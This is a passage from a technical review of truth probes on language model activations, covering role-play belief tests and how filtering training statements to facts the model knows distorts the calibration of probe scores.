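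The table may overstate the progress, because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. A probe that barely beats guessing on all six topics would still score 6. Bao and colleagues did not rerun the test on LLaMA 30B, so they don't show why the 2023 probes failed. Part of the difference may be due to the choice of layers, since the 2023 probes read layers close to the model's output and Bao and colleagues read layers near the middle or earlier.

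In a note, the 2024 journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* grants that if a model represents truth especially clearly, a probe might pick it out even though the labels don't require it. If this were happening, one would expect the better results on negation seen in stronger models, but those results would also fit a model that clearly represents what most informed people accept. Bao and colleagues say their probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts.

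A fault in the model is as much of a problem for someone using a probe as a fault in the probe. The LLaMA 30B probes scored over 80% on plain scientific facts, and no one could have predicted from that score that they would do badly on statements containing "not".

### Outdated beliefs and role-play

Researchers can use hindsight to label statements that earlier experts got wrong. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used such statements to test whether a model that plays a historical character also comes to represent the character's beliefs as true. They chose 15 characters, including Darwin. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

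They trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's statements and rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They used several methods to get Llama 3.3 70B to play the characters. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model answered 98% of questions about its identity as the character would, but the probe's average score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were true and accepted both in the character's time and today scored 0.86.

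The model's behaviour followed a similar pattern. When challenged ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."), it stood by the character's false beliefs 14% of the time and the era's true beliefs 65% of the time. The probe was evidently detecting more than what the character would say.

Deeper training had a larger effect. Training the model on a written account of the character's outlook, and on its own self-descriptions in character, raised the scores of the false beliefs by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material such as bad medical advice makes a model behave badly in general, caused the largest shift. It raised the scores of false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28.

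The readings move when training changes what a model will defend, but barely move when it only changes how the model talks, which makes it more plausible that the probe tracks something like belief. The probe could still be tracking present-day consensus, though. Hardly anyone believes in the aether now, so a probe that detected what modern reference works accept would also give it a low score. Sturgeon and colleagues add that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

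The 0.43 is also a reason to be careful about treating middling scores as a sign that the model is unsure. Since fine-tuning added only 0.05, these falsehoods must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, far above the average of 0 for the falsehoods used to set the scale. But falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected got similar scores, so the cause may be the type of sentence rather than any doubt about the aether.

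Other role-play results are less favourable to probes. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight probes on 8,916 answers given in character. The probes did especially badly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. Comparing a character's false answers with an ordinary assistant's true ones is an easier test, because a probe can pass it by detecting the character. The researchers call for training data in which truth varies independently of such cues.

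### The effect of context on the score

Some changes of context hardly affect the probes. Bao and colleagues put five worked examples before each multiple-choice question, and the probes responded to the final answer in almost the same way whether all five examples were right or three were wrong.

Other changes can make a probe fail or shift all its scores. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain sentences, then tested it on new ones in chat format. At layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, the probe still ranked true above false with an AUROC of 0.92, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance. Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction, and the cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

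Even at layer 56, the chat format shifted all the scores up or down together, so the paper reports differences between groups of statements rather than raw scores. Such a shift preserves the ranking of statements but distorts the scores as measures of uncertainty. For example, if a format adds 2 to every total before the sigmoid, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.88. Correcting the shift requires knowing where the midpoint should lie in the new format, and well-known facts are a poor guide to that because they supply few examples of middling confidence.

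## Why and how do researchers choose statements the model already knows?

Researchers choose mostly well-known facts to train truth probes because a label records whether a statement is true, while the probe is meant to detect whether the model believes it. The label matches the belief only where the model is right, so researchers try to keep the statements the model knows and drop the rest. This also removes most of the statements the model is unsure about.

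### Labels and the model's beliefs

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad distinguish the distribution of labels in a dataset, which comes from human knowledge, from the distribution the model would produce, which comes from its training. Their example is the statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Anyone can check a map and label it false, but nobody can look up how the model would label it. If the training data never mentioned Bissau, the model may not treat the statement as either true or false. Probing methods usually assume that the two distributions are the same. Where they differ, a probe may reflect the researchers' labels instead of what the model learned.

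A statement's truth label can differ from the model's credence in two ways. For example, the statement "Bissau is in Congo" is false, so its label is 0. If the model believes the statement, the label is the opposite of its belief. If the model has no information about Bissau, a sensible credence would be low but above 0, because the city could be in many other countries.

A probe trained on truth labels can still follow the model's opinion. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested what happens when truth and opinion conflict. Lu sampled eight answers per question from four models, on mathematics and films, and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Each model then judged one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers to each question, and sometimes rejected the right one or endorsed the wrong one.

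Lu built mean-difference probes from correctness labels alone, using activations from before the model was asked for its judgement. Lu then tested the mathematics probes on films and vice versa. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to score wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for that ordering. This is encouraging evidence that probes can read a model's opinion, at least about its own answers. However, Lu discarded every judgement in which the model's probability of "yes" was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the result does not cover cases where the model was unsure.

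### The principle of charity

Herrmann and Levinstein defend starting with statements the model already knows by appealing to the principle of charity. Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to begin by assuming that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true. They compare the task to interpreting an unknown language, where the weather is a good starting point because a speaker is usually right about whether it is raining.

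If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a low score, the probe may have failed, or it may have correctly detected that the model believes the statement is false. Researchers can make the second explanation unlikely by choosing statements the model almost certainly knows. A low score is then evidence that the probe failed.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data. This is closer to David Lewis's version of the principle, on which an interpreter should also attribute the errors that anyone with the same evidence would have made. They rejected this requirement as impractical because it is hard to say which falsehoods a system should reasonably believe after reading most of the high-quality internet. They also think true beliefs do more to explain why models perform well. Once a method can identify true beliefs, they would extend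 it to systematically false ones.

The argument is a good reason to start with statements the model knows, but not to use only those. To learn how the model expresses uncertainty, researchers also need statements it is uncertain about.

### What the filters remove

Filters differ in whether they select on correctness, confidence or both. Suppose a model classifies 100 statements as true or false. It is correct with high confidence on 60, correct with low confidence on 15, wrong with low confidence on 15, and wrong with high confidence on 10. A filter on correctness keeps 75 statements, including 15 low-confidence ones. A filter on confidence keeps 70, including 10 whose labels contradict the model's answers. A filter on both keeps 60 and removes every low-confidence statement.

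The simplest method is to rely on the researcher's judgement. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements that their models were very likely to understand, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". They wanted to study how models represent truth without also measuring how much the models know. This method is meant to select statements that the model gets right and is confident about, but it depends on a guess about what the model knows.

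Some experiments on probes trained without labels filter whole datasets, using only those on which a probe trained with labels reaches 90% accuracy. This ensures that there is something for the new method to find. The filter selects for the probe's correctness rather than the model's, and a dataset that passes can still contain statements the model is unsure about.

A third option is to keep questions that a smaller model answers correctly, on the assumption that larger models will know them too. Hager and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B to simulate a future in which models can easily answer all the available labelled questions. Their three larger models answered over 90% of the remaining questions correctly. The filter only checks whether the smaller model answered correctly, so a question can pass because of a lucky guess.

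Models also differ in what they know. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in pairs. In TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, both models in a pair knew about 82% of the questions that at least one of them knew. The figure was about 64% in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

Testing the model itself avoids this problem. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, wanted their spam and dishonesty probes to detect those properties rather than the model's factual accuracy. For spam, they asked the model whether each email was spam. They kept a spam email if the model's raw score for "Yes" was higher than its raw score for "No", and an ordinary email if it was lower.

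This threshold selects emails only by whether the model answers correctly. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, a difference of d corresponds to a probability of sigmoid(d) for "Yes", so a spam email passes even if the difference is 0.1 and the probability is only 0.52. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that their threshold includes cases where the model is highly uncertain, and they plan to require a larger difference. A minimum of 2, for example, would keep only emails where the model gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.88. That would make the dataset cleaner for detecting spam but would remove the uncertain examples that someone measuring uncertainty needs.

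Simhi and colleagues took the model's most likely answer to each question, plus five randomly sampled answers, and compared all six with the answer key.

| Dataset | All six right | One to five right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65–67% | 3–4% | 29–32% |
| Natural Questions | 31–35% | about 5% | 60–64% |

They set the middle group aside because it was so small, but the models may have been unsure more often than its size suggests. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely answers by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a single rival 0.3, and each answer is one token long. Sampling at 0.5 raises the right answer's probability to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. The model's most likely answer is right, and all five samples would also be right about 43% of the time (0.845⁵).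 Many moderately unsure answers would therefore be classed as fully known.

The group with no right answers also includes both questions where the model confidently repeats one mistake and questions where it gives a different wrong answer each time. This is one reason Simhi and colleagues treat knowledge and certainty as separate.

Even six right answers do not guarantee a right answer in another context. Simhi and colleagues asked the models these questions again with different instructions, some of which were simply requests for accuracy. The models got 4–6% of the TriviaQA questions wrong and 7–14% of the Natural Questions ones. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

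Some evidence suggests that the filter tracks knowledge. On TriviaQA, shifting the model's activations towards those of correct answers fixed 13–21% of these new errors, but only 5–7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly.

| What the filter keeps | What it selects on |
|---|---|
| Statements that researchers consider simple and settled | Presumed correctness and confidence |
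| Datasets where a labelled probe reaches 90% | The probe's correctness |
| Questions a smaller model answers correctly | The smaller model's correctness |
| Items the model itself answers correctly once | Correctness |
| Judgements with a probability far from 0.5, whether right or wrong | Confidence |
| Items with a right answer and a large margin | Both |
| Questions the model answers correctly every time | Both, approximately |

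### The dilemma

When a dataset includes statements the model doesn't know, their labels misrepresent the model's state. But if researchers remove those statements, the probe's data contains no examples the model is unsure about.

If a probe is trained on truth labels for statements the model is unsure about, the harm depends on the model's calibration. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in each of 100 statements. Each label then differs from the model's credence, by 0.3 if the statement is true and by 0.7 if it is false. But if 70 of the statements are true, the labels average 0.7, and a probe that can recognise this group will tend to give it a score of 0.7, which matches the model's credence. If the model is overconfident and only 50 are true, the probe will tend towards 0.5. So a probe can learn the model's credences from truth labels only where those credences are already calibrated,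 and a researcher usually doesn't know in advance where that is.

Removing statements the model doesn't know avoids these misleading labels, but the probe's scores for statements the model is unsure about then depend on how the probe extrapolates from those the model is sure about. The problem is more direct for probes that predict whether the model's answer is right, such as those of Hager and colleagues. If the model answers every training question correctly, all the labels are the same and the probe can't learn to tell right answers from wrong ones.

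Filtering on correctness alone leaves some unsure statements in the dataset. In the example of 100 statements, it keeps the 15 on which the model leaned the right way and removes the 15 on which it leaned the wrong way. The model's weak leanings were right half the time before filtering but are always right afterwards, so the labels would encourage a probe to treat a weak leaning as a certainty.

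Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad handle unknown statements by giving them a separate class, with statements about invented entities as examples. Another approach is to look for real statements that the model treats as plausible but not as clearly true or false.

### Statements a model might plausibly produce

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built two such datasets. They objected that Azaria and Mitchell's dataset did not account for what each model knew and that its false statements were too easy to reject. They first repeated the original experiment on Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, and got nearly the same results.

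For the first new dataset, the researchers made the false statements more plausible. They filled each template with every available value and measured each sentence's perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the sentence a higher probability. If the true version was not among the 10% of versions with the lowest perplexity, they dropped the fact because the model probably didn't know it. Otherwise, they sampled a false version from those with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one. In the original dataset, a false statement about tantalum gave its symbol as Cs. The new method replaced this with Tm for Llama 2, which is closer to the correct symbol, Ta. The new dataset for Llama 2 had 116 statements about animals, compared with 1,008 in the original.

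The second dataset contained about 5,000 sentences for each model, written by the model itself. Each model answered each TriviaQA question ten times in full sentences, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers against the key. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right about half the time, which they took as a sign that it had some relevant knowledge but was prone to error. For example, Llama 2 wrote both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". Simhi and colleagues set aside roughly this group of questions.

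The table shows the probes' average accuracy on topics or quiz sources left out of training, at layer 16 for Llama 2 and layer 20 for OPT. The first three rows cover the five topics that come from tables.

| Training statements | Test statements | Llama 2-7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 83% | 72% |
| Original | Plausible | 74% | 65% |
| Plausible | Plausible | 77% | 64% |
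| Model's own answers | Model's own answers | 59% | 58% |

Servedio and colleagues conclude that the earlier findings hold in part. The probes still work when false statements are more plausible, but less well. In the plausible set, false statements often had lower perplexity than true ones, so the probes were not simply detecting likely text. Accuracy varied widely between topics. Llama 2 probes trained on the original statements were 89% accurate on plausible statements about cities, but only 58% accurate on those about animals. Servedio and colleagues also point out that the knowledge filter may be weak, because models often give similar perplexity to sentences they saw in training and sentences they didn't.

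The result for the models' own answers is much worse, and changing the cut-off between true and false did not help, although it had helped on an earlier set of 245 sentences written by OPT. On those sentences, the reproduced probes at layer 28 were 64% accurate with the usual cut-off of 0.5 and 72% accurate with tuned cut-offs, which averaged 0.83. At that average cut-off, a score of 0.7 would indicate that a sentence was false, rather than mild confidence that it was true.

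It is hard to say why the probes did so badly on the TriviaQA answers. These sentences differ from the template statements in style and range of topics, and Servedio and colleagues also took them from questions the model answered inconsistently. Separating these causes would require testing the probes on sentences the model wrote about questions it answers consistently.

Even a probe that read the model's credences perfectly could have low accuracy here. If a model is evenly split between Arthur and Lancelot, its credence in each is about 0.5, which can't show which answer is true. (If its wrong answers were spread over many names, the right one would have a clearly higher credence than any other.) A probe that measures uncertainty should give such sentences scores near 0.5, but accuracy doesn't measure whether it does.

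## What does a probe learn when the model is sure of every training statement?

If a model is sure of every training statement, a probe can learn to predict whether the model considers a new statement more likely true or false. But the training data contain little information about how close to 0.5 the probe's score should be when the model is less sure. Two probes can classify every training statement correctly and rank all statements identically, yet score the same statement 0.57 and 0.95 when the model's credence in it is 0.73.

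### A probe with one number to fit

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. It is easiest to follow in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's credence and log is the natural logarithm. Credences of 0.5, 0.73 and 0.98 correspond to log-odds of 0, 1 and 4. Negative log-odds mean the model leans towards "false". The sigmoid function converts log-odds back into a credence.

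Let z be the model's log-odds for a statement. Suppose the model is calibrated, so that 73% of the statements at z = 1 are true. Suppose also that a probe can read z from a single direction in the model's activations. The probe's score is then sigmoid(a·z), and training only has to find the slope a. With a slope of 1, the score equals the model's credence. A smaller slope pulls every score towards 0.5, and a larger one pushes scores towards 0 or 1.

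Real probes have thousands of weights, and nobody knows whether models store anything as convenient as z. The example is deliberately easy for the probe, so any problem in it comes from the choice of training statements.

Suppose researchers keep 1,000 statements, half at z = 4 and half at z = −4. The model's credence in its own answer is 0.982 for each statement, so it should be wrong on about 18 of them.

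| | Labelled true | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| z = 4 | 491 | 9 |
| z = −4 | 9 | 491 |

Fitting this kind of probe is called logistic regression. *Bring More Data!*, a paper on that method, gives the solution for a two-by-two table. Here, the fitted log-odds of the two rows differ by log((491 × 491)/(9 × 9)), which is 8. The rows also differ by 8 in z, so the slope is 1, as it should be.

All the evidence for that slope comes from the 18 mistakes. Chance would usually produce between 10 and 26 of them, which would put the slope between about 0.9 and 1.15. That range is precise enough for most purposes, but anything that adds or removes a few mistakes will change the slope. If the model were even surer, with z at 7 or −7, it would make fewer than one mistake on average in 1,000 statements, with a 40% chance of making none.

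### Selecting on confidence and selecting on correctness

The filter in this example looks only at the model's confidence. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, a paper about shrinking large datasets, derive a formula that shows why such a filter leaves the slope alone. For statements with the same activation,

log-odds in the selected sample = log-odds before selection + log(share of true statements kept / share of false statements kept)

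A filter on confidence keeps true and false statements with the same z at the same rate, so the last term is log 1 = 0. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) describes this kind of selection bias as much easier to deal with, because it changes the mix of inputs but not the relation between inputs and labels.

A filter on correctness uses the label, so it does change that relation. Suppose researchers drop half of the model's mistakes. At z = 4, the mistakes are the false statements, so the filter keeps all the true statements and half the false ones. This adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds. At z = −4, it subtracts the same amount. The log-odds in the sample are now 4.69 and −4.69, so the slope is 4.69/4, or about 1.17.

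This distortion is harmful because its opposite signs push the two sides apart, which no change to the probe's bias b can undo. By contrast, when researchers balance a dataset by discarding two thirds of its false statements, they add log 3 to the log-odds of every statement, whatever its z, and can correct for this by subtracting log 3 from b.

*Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (2011) traces this kind of bias to the economist James Heckman's 1979 work on labour supply, where a researcher typically sees wages only for people who have jobs. In Heckman's model, bias arises only when the unobserved factors that affect who enters the sample are correlated with those that affect the outcome. A filter on correctness is an extreme case, because the outcome helps decide which statements stay.

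Labelling errors have the opposite effect on the slope. If labellers get 2% of the 1,000 labels wrong at random, about 37 labels contradict the model instead of 18, and the slope falls to 0.81.

| What researchers do with the 1,000 statements | Labels that contradict the model | Best-fitting slope | Score at z = 1 (credence 0.73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 18 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Drop half the mistakes | 9 | 1.17 | 0.76 |
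| Keep them all, with 2% of labels wrong | 37 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Drop all the mistakes | 0 | None (infinite) | Depends on the training settings |
| Drop all the mistakes, with 2% of the remaining labels wrong | 20 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The apparent success in the last row is a coincidence. Once the model's own mistakes are gone, the only labels that contradict it are labelling errors, so the slope depends on how common those errors are and contains no information about the model's uncertainty. The slope would be 1.73 if 0.1% of labels were wrong, and 0.74 if 5% were wrong.

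### When no mistakes are left

After researchers drop all the mistakes, every statement at z = 4 is true and every statement at z = −4 is false. The data are now separable, and the formula for the slope divides by zero. Raising the slope always brings the scores closer to the labels and lowers the average loss, which is 0.26 at a slope of 0.3, 0.018 at a slope of 1, and 0.000006 at a slope of 3.

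This problem is well known in statistics. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, cite a theorem by Albert and Anderson that logistic regression has a finite best fit only if the two classes overlap. A computer always returns finite weights, even when the classes don't overlap, so in that case something other than the data must determine the size of the weights.

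One possibility is that the size of the weights depends on when training stops. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the loss. They proved that on separable data the overall size of the weights keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the example, with a starting slope of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the slope is about 1.3 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 1,000 and 2.4 after 10,000. For the same reason, statistics programs with different stopping rules can give very different estimates on the same separated data, as *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* points out.

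Another possibility is a regularisation penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows with the weights and so limits their size. Suppose researchers add (λ/2)·a² to the average loss, where λ is a number they choose.

| Penalty strength λ | Slope | Training accuracy | Score at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.57 |
| 0.072 | 1 | 100% | 0.73 |
| 0.000008 | 3 | 100% | 0.95 |

Only the middle row gives the model's credence, and the training data give no reason to choose it over the others. Testing the probe on held-out statements that went through the same filter doesn't help, because a larger slope will fit those better too. The three probes also rank any set of new statements identically, since a higher z gives a higher score at every positive slope. Their AUROCs are therefore the same, and a paper that reports only accuracy and AUROC would not reveal the difference.

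The mean-difference probe uses no loss or penalty, but its scale is just as arbitrary. In the filtered example, the average true statement is at 4 and the average false one at −4, so the weight is 8, and a statement at z = 1 scores sigmoid(8), or 0.9997. If the model stored the same information at a tenth of the scale, the weight would be 0.8, and the same statement would be at z = 0.1 and score 0.52. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out more generally that such probes output a distance from a boundary. A sigmoid maps this distance to a number between 0 and 1 but doesn't make it a calibrated probability.

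### Why the direction survives

Soudry and colleagues proved that, although the weights keep growing, their direction converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent treatment of deep learning theory, therefore stresses the distinction between scale and direction when the data are separable. Convergence is slow. The difference between the current direction and the final one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log(steps), so training can improve the direction long after the loss is close to zero.

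In *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples*, Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (2024) studied data whose labels contain a controllable amount of noise, and derived limits on how far the fitted weights can be from the correct ones. As the noise falls, the guarantee improves for the direction of the weights but worsens for their scale. When there is very little noise, the direction is about as accurate as it would be with none, but the fitted scale is large whatever its correct value.

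The cleanest and best-known statements are therefore a sensible choice for training a truth probe to classify or rank, but a poor one for training it to measure uncertainty. The scale can only come from statements on which the model's leaning and the label sometimes disagree.

The theory does not guarantee that the probe finds the direction researchers want. The direction with the widest gap depends on the statements closest to the boundary, which are the least clear-cut examples in the training set. If truth and common belief coincide in every example, the direction may be a mixture of the two.

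### Separation outside language models

Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, give an example from a survey about trips to Lake Somerville in Texas. Everyone in the survey who had paid the lake's annual user fee had also visited it. A standard program estimated the fee's effect as 15.98 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 603. It gave one fee-payer a probability of over 0.99999 of making the trip. When the researchers used a different formula to link the inputs to the probability, the program warned that it had failed to converge but still returned an ordinary-looking result, in which the same person's probability was 0.80.

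Rusch and colleagues say that near-certain predictions like the first may be misplaced unless the real process is as clear-cut as the sample. Perhaps everyone who pays the fee does visit the lake, or perhaps the survey missed the few who don't. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that separation is not evidence that the true probabilities are 0 or 1.

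When researchers select only statements the model knows, the second explanation is certain. The sample contains no mistakes because they removed the statements the model got wrong, and the model will make mistakes on other statements.

A common remedy for separation is Firth's correction, a small penalty that keeps the estimates finite. In the example, it has the same effect as adding half a correct answer and half a mistake to the data. With 982 correct answers and no mistakes, the slope becomes log(982.5/0.5)/4, or 1.90, and a statement at z = 1 scores 0.87. With ten times as many statements, the slope would be 2.47 and the score 0.92. More data of the same kind make the reading worse, since each extra correct answer counts as further evidence that the model is never wrong.

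Collecting more data helps when separation is an accident of a small sample, as Rusch and colleagues note, because mistakes eventually turn up, but it can't help when a filter removes every mistake. Rusch and colleagues also mention that some statisticians think penalties don't really solve the problem of drawing conclusions from separated data. That seems right here, since the penalty provides an estimate that the data alone don't.

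### Probes with thousands of weights

Even an unfiltered dataset can be separable if the activations have enough dimensions. Candès and Sur describe Thomas Cover's result that, in large datasets, a linear boundary can almost certainly separate labels assigned by coin flips if the number of dimensions is more than half the number of examples. By that rule, a linear probe on 4,000-dimensional activations could fit random labels without error on nearly 8,000 statements, which is more than many truth-labelled datasets contain.

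In the simplified example, the probe's only input is z, so it can't fit the model's 18 mistakes. A probe with thousands of weights can use irrelevant features of those 18 sentences to give each one the right label, and then nothing limits the size of its weights.

Candès and Sur extended Cover's result to labels that depend on the inputs, and found that this dependence makes separation easier. Unequal classes also make it easier. If 90% of the labels are the same and the inputs carry no information about them, the threshold falls from half the number of examples to about a quarter. So if a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that uses 4,000 activation values to predict whether its answers are right would need about 16,000 questions to avoid separation, and more if the activations are informative.

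These results assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution. Activations don't follow one exactly, so the thresholds are only a rough guide.

The scale can also be wrong when the data are not separable. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer cite a simulation with 4,000 examples and 800 inputs in which the fitted weights were systematically too large. A penalty on large weights can counteract this, and researchers can tune its strength on held-out statements. But if those statements contain no mistakes, tuning will select the penalty that produces the most extreme scores.

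### A signal that never varies in training

So far we have represented the model's uncertainty as position along one line, with statements it is sure about at the ends and those it is unsure about in the middle. A model might instead represent lack of knowledge along a separate direction. Suppose each activation contains the model's leaning and a second number, u, which is 0 for familiar subjects and 1 for unfamiliar ones. A sentence about an invented city might get a leaning of 4 because it sounds like a true sentence about geography, but a u of 1 because the model knows nothing about the city.

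In training, every subject is familiar, so u is always 0. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training activations to the weights, as the update rule in Soudry and colleagues' paper shows, so the weight on u never changes. If that weight starts at 0, the probe ignores u and gives the sentence about the invented city a score of 0.98, even with a perfect slope of 1. If it starts at a random value, it shifts the scores of all unfamiliar statements by an arbitrary amount. Other training methods can change the weight, but labels on statements about familiar subjects provide no information about what it should be, however many there are.

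Adding unfamiliar statements to the training data would not be enough for an ordinary linear probe. A weight on u moves the scores of all unfamiliar statements in the same direction, but ignorance should lower high scores and raise low ones. The probe would need a way to combine u and the leaning, such as a term that shrinks the leaning when u is high, or a separate output for statements the model has no grounds to judge.

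There is some evidence for such a signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models and report that the models encode a third type of signal, distinct from those for true and false. They also show that a mean-difference probe places "neither" statements well inside the regions it classifies as confidently true or confidently false, which is the failure expected from the example. However, their "neither" statements are about invented names. A model could have a signal for names it has never seen without using it for real statements that it has only partly learned.

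### A curve with no data in the middle

The example also assumed that log-odds rise in a straight line along the probe's direction. Let s be a statement's position along that direction, and suppose the training statements are all at s = 4 or s = −4. The three relations below agree exactly at those two points. (For negative s, each is the mirror image.)

| True relation between s and log-odds | Credence at s = 4 | Credence at s = 2 | Credence at s = 1 |
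|---|---|---|---|
| s³/16 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| s | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 2√s | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The data cannot show which relation holds, even with all the model's mistakes included and every label correct. A linear probe gives the readings in the second row because its formula is a straight line. A more flexible probe could fit a curve, but only where it has examples.

Spreading out the training statements doesn't entirely solve the problem for a linear probe. Fithian and Hastie explain that when the true relation is not a straight line, logistic regression fits the best straight line for its sample, and a different sample can have a very different best line. In their imaginary example, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A model without a term for this interaction estimates that oatmeal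 multiplies the odds of disease by about 4 when fitted to the whole population, but by 0.44 when fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, a standard sampling practice in medicine. The usual correction for unequal sampling doesn't fix this, because it adjusts only the intercept.

A truth probe could go wrong in the same way if, for instance, its direction tracked credence well for common facts and poorly for obscure ones. The fitted slope would then depend on the mix of common and obscure facts in the training set, as well as on the model.

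### Would a perfect fit give the model's credence?

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe's scores need not be the model's credences, even if researchers train the probe on plenty of statements the model is unsure about, with correct labels and no filter, and the scores match how often the statements are true. Their reason is that training penalises the probe, but not the model, for the probabilities the probe outputs.

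The argument depends on how scoring normally reveals beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein describe paying a person for a forecast x according to the Brier score, which pays $1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and $1 − x² if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects to earn 79 cents by announcing 0.7, 75 cents by announcing 0.9, and 70 cents by announcing 1. An honest forecast has the highest expected payment, so it is good evidence of the person's credence. The cross-entropy loss used to train probes also gives honest forecasts the best expected score.

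In a probing experiment, the probe outputs the probability, and training adjusts only the probe's weights to reduce the loss. The probe's score therefore tracks how often the statements are true, even where the model is overconfident. For example, suppose the model's log-odds are 4 (a credence of 0.98) on statements of which only 88% are true (log-odds of 2). The best-fitting slope is then 0.5, and the probe gives these statements 0.88.

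Training a language model to predict text gives no direct reason to expect that its credences about the world are calibrated, or that a probe's scores match them. This training minimises the same kind of loss on the next token, which could encourage well-calibrated probabilities inside the model. But that loss applies to predictions of what someone will write next, and a widespread misconception can be a good prediction.

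Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that a probe's reading must meet further conditions before it counts as a credence, including three they borrow from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation pattern represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it to do its task, and it can be wrong. A good fit to labels establishes only the first condition. Experiments that shift activations along a probe's direction and change the model's answers are evidence for the second, but they mostly test the direction, not the scale of the probe's scores. To support the scale, a researcher would have to show that the model treats a statement scored 0.73 as probably but not certainly true.

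### Can recalibration repair the scale?

Recalibration adjusts a probe's scores after training. The simplest version, temperature scaling, divides every total by a constant T before applying the sigmoid function. T is the value that minimises the loss on a separate set of labelled statements. In the example, a probe with a slope of 3 needs a T of 3, and one with a slope of 0.3 needs a T of 0.3.

If the separate set also contains only statements the model knows, recalibration fails for the same reason as training. With no mistakes in the set, the loss keeps falling as the temperature T approaches 0, which pushes every score towards 0 or 1. Hager and colleagues make this objection to temperature scaling and two more elaborate versions of it, all designed to rescale a model's own output probabilities. All three methods assume that the model is more confident on some of the calibration data than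 on the rest.

Recalibration works well in the example when it uses the right data. Suppose researchers label 200 statements at z = 1 or z = −1 and keep the ones the model gets wrong, which should number about 54. The corrected slope will usually be between 0.7 and 1.3, so a statement at z = 1 will score between 0.67 and 0.79, a large improvement on a range from 0.57 to 0.95. Two hundred statements is a small number, but for a strong model they would have to be hard questions. Hager and colleagues put the overall cost of GPQA at around $120,000 for 398 questions, and at that rate 200 would cost about $60,000.

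Temperature scaling corrects only the scale of the probe's scores, so it can't add a weight for a signal that the probe ignores or straighten a curve. A more flexible method could correct the curve, given labelled statements at every level of confidence. But any recalibration against truth labels moves the scores towards the frequency of truth, so for an overconfident model it would move them away from the model's credences.

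Statements that nobody can label, such as the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars, could supply one fixed point, since their scores should be about 0.5. Testing a probe on them would show whether its scores are all too high or whether it misses a separate signal for ignorance. The test would not reveal the slope, because at z = 0, a·z is 0 for every value of a. The probe with a slope of 0.3 and the probe with a slope of 3 would both pass.

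## Do probes trained on easy questions measure uncertainty on hard ones?

Current evidence suggests that probes trained on easy questions mostly do not measure uncertainty on hard ones. They can often still separate right answers from wrong ones, but their scores tend to stay near the high values that suited the easy questions. In the most direct test, one probe's scores averaged about 0.97 on a set of answers when only a quarter of them were right.

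Researchers had some reason to expect probes trained on easy questions to do better on hard ones, because two studies in 2023 and 2024 found that training on easy examples works well for hard examples. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation.

### Easy training data for hard questions

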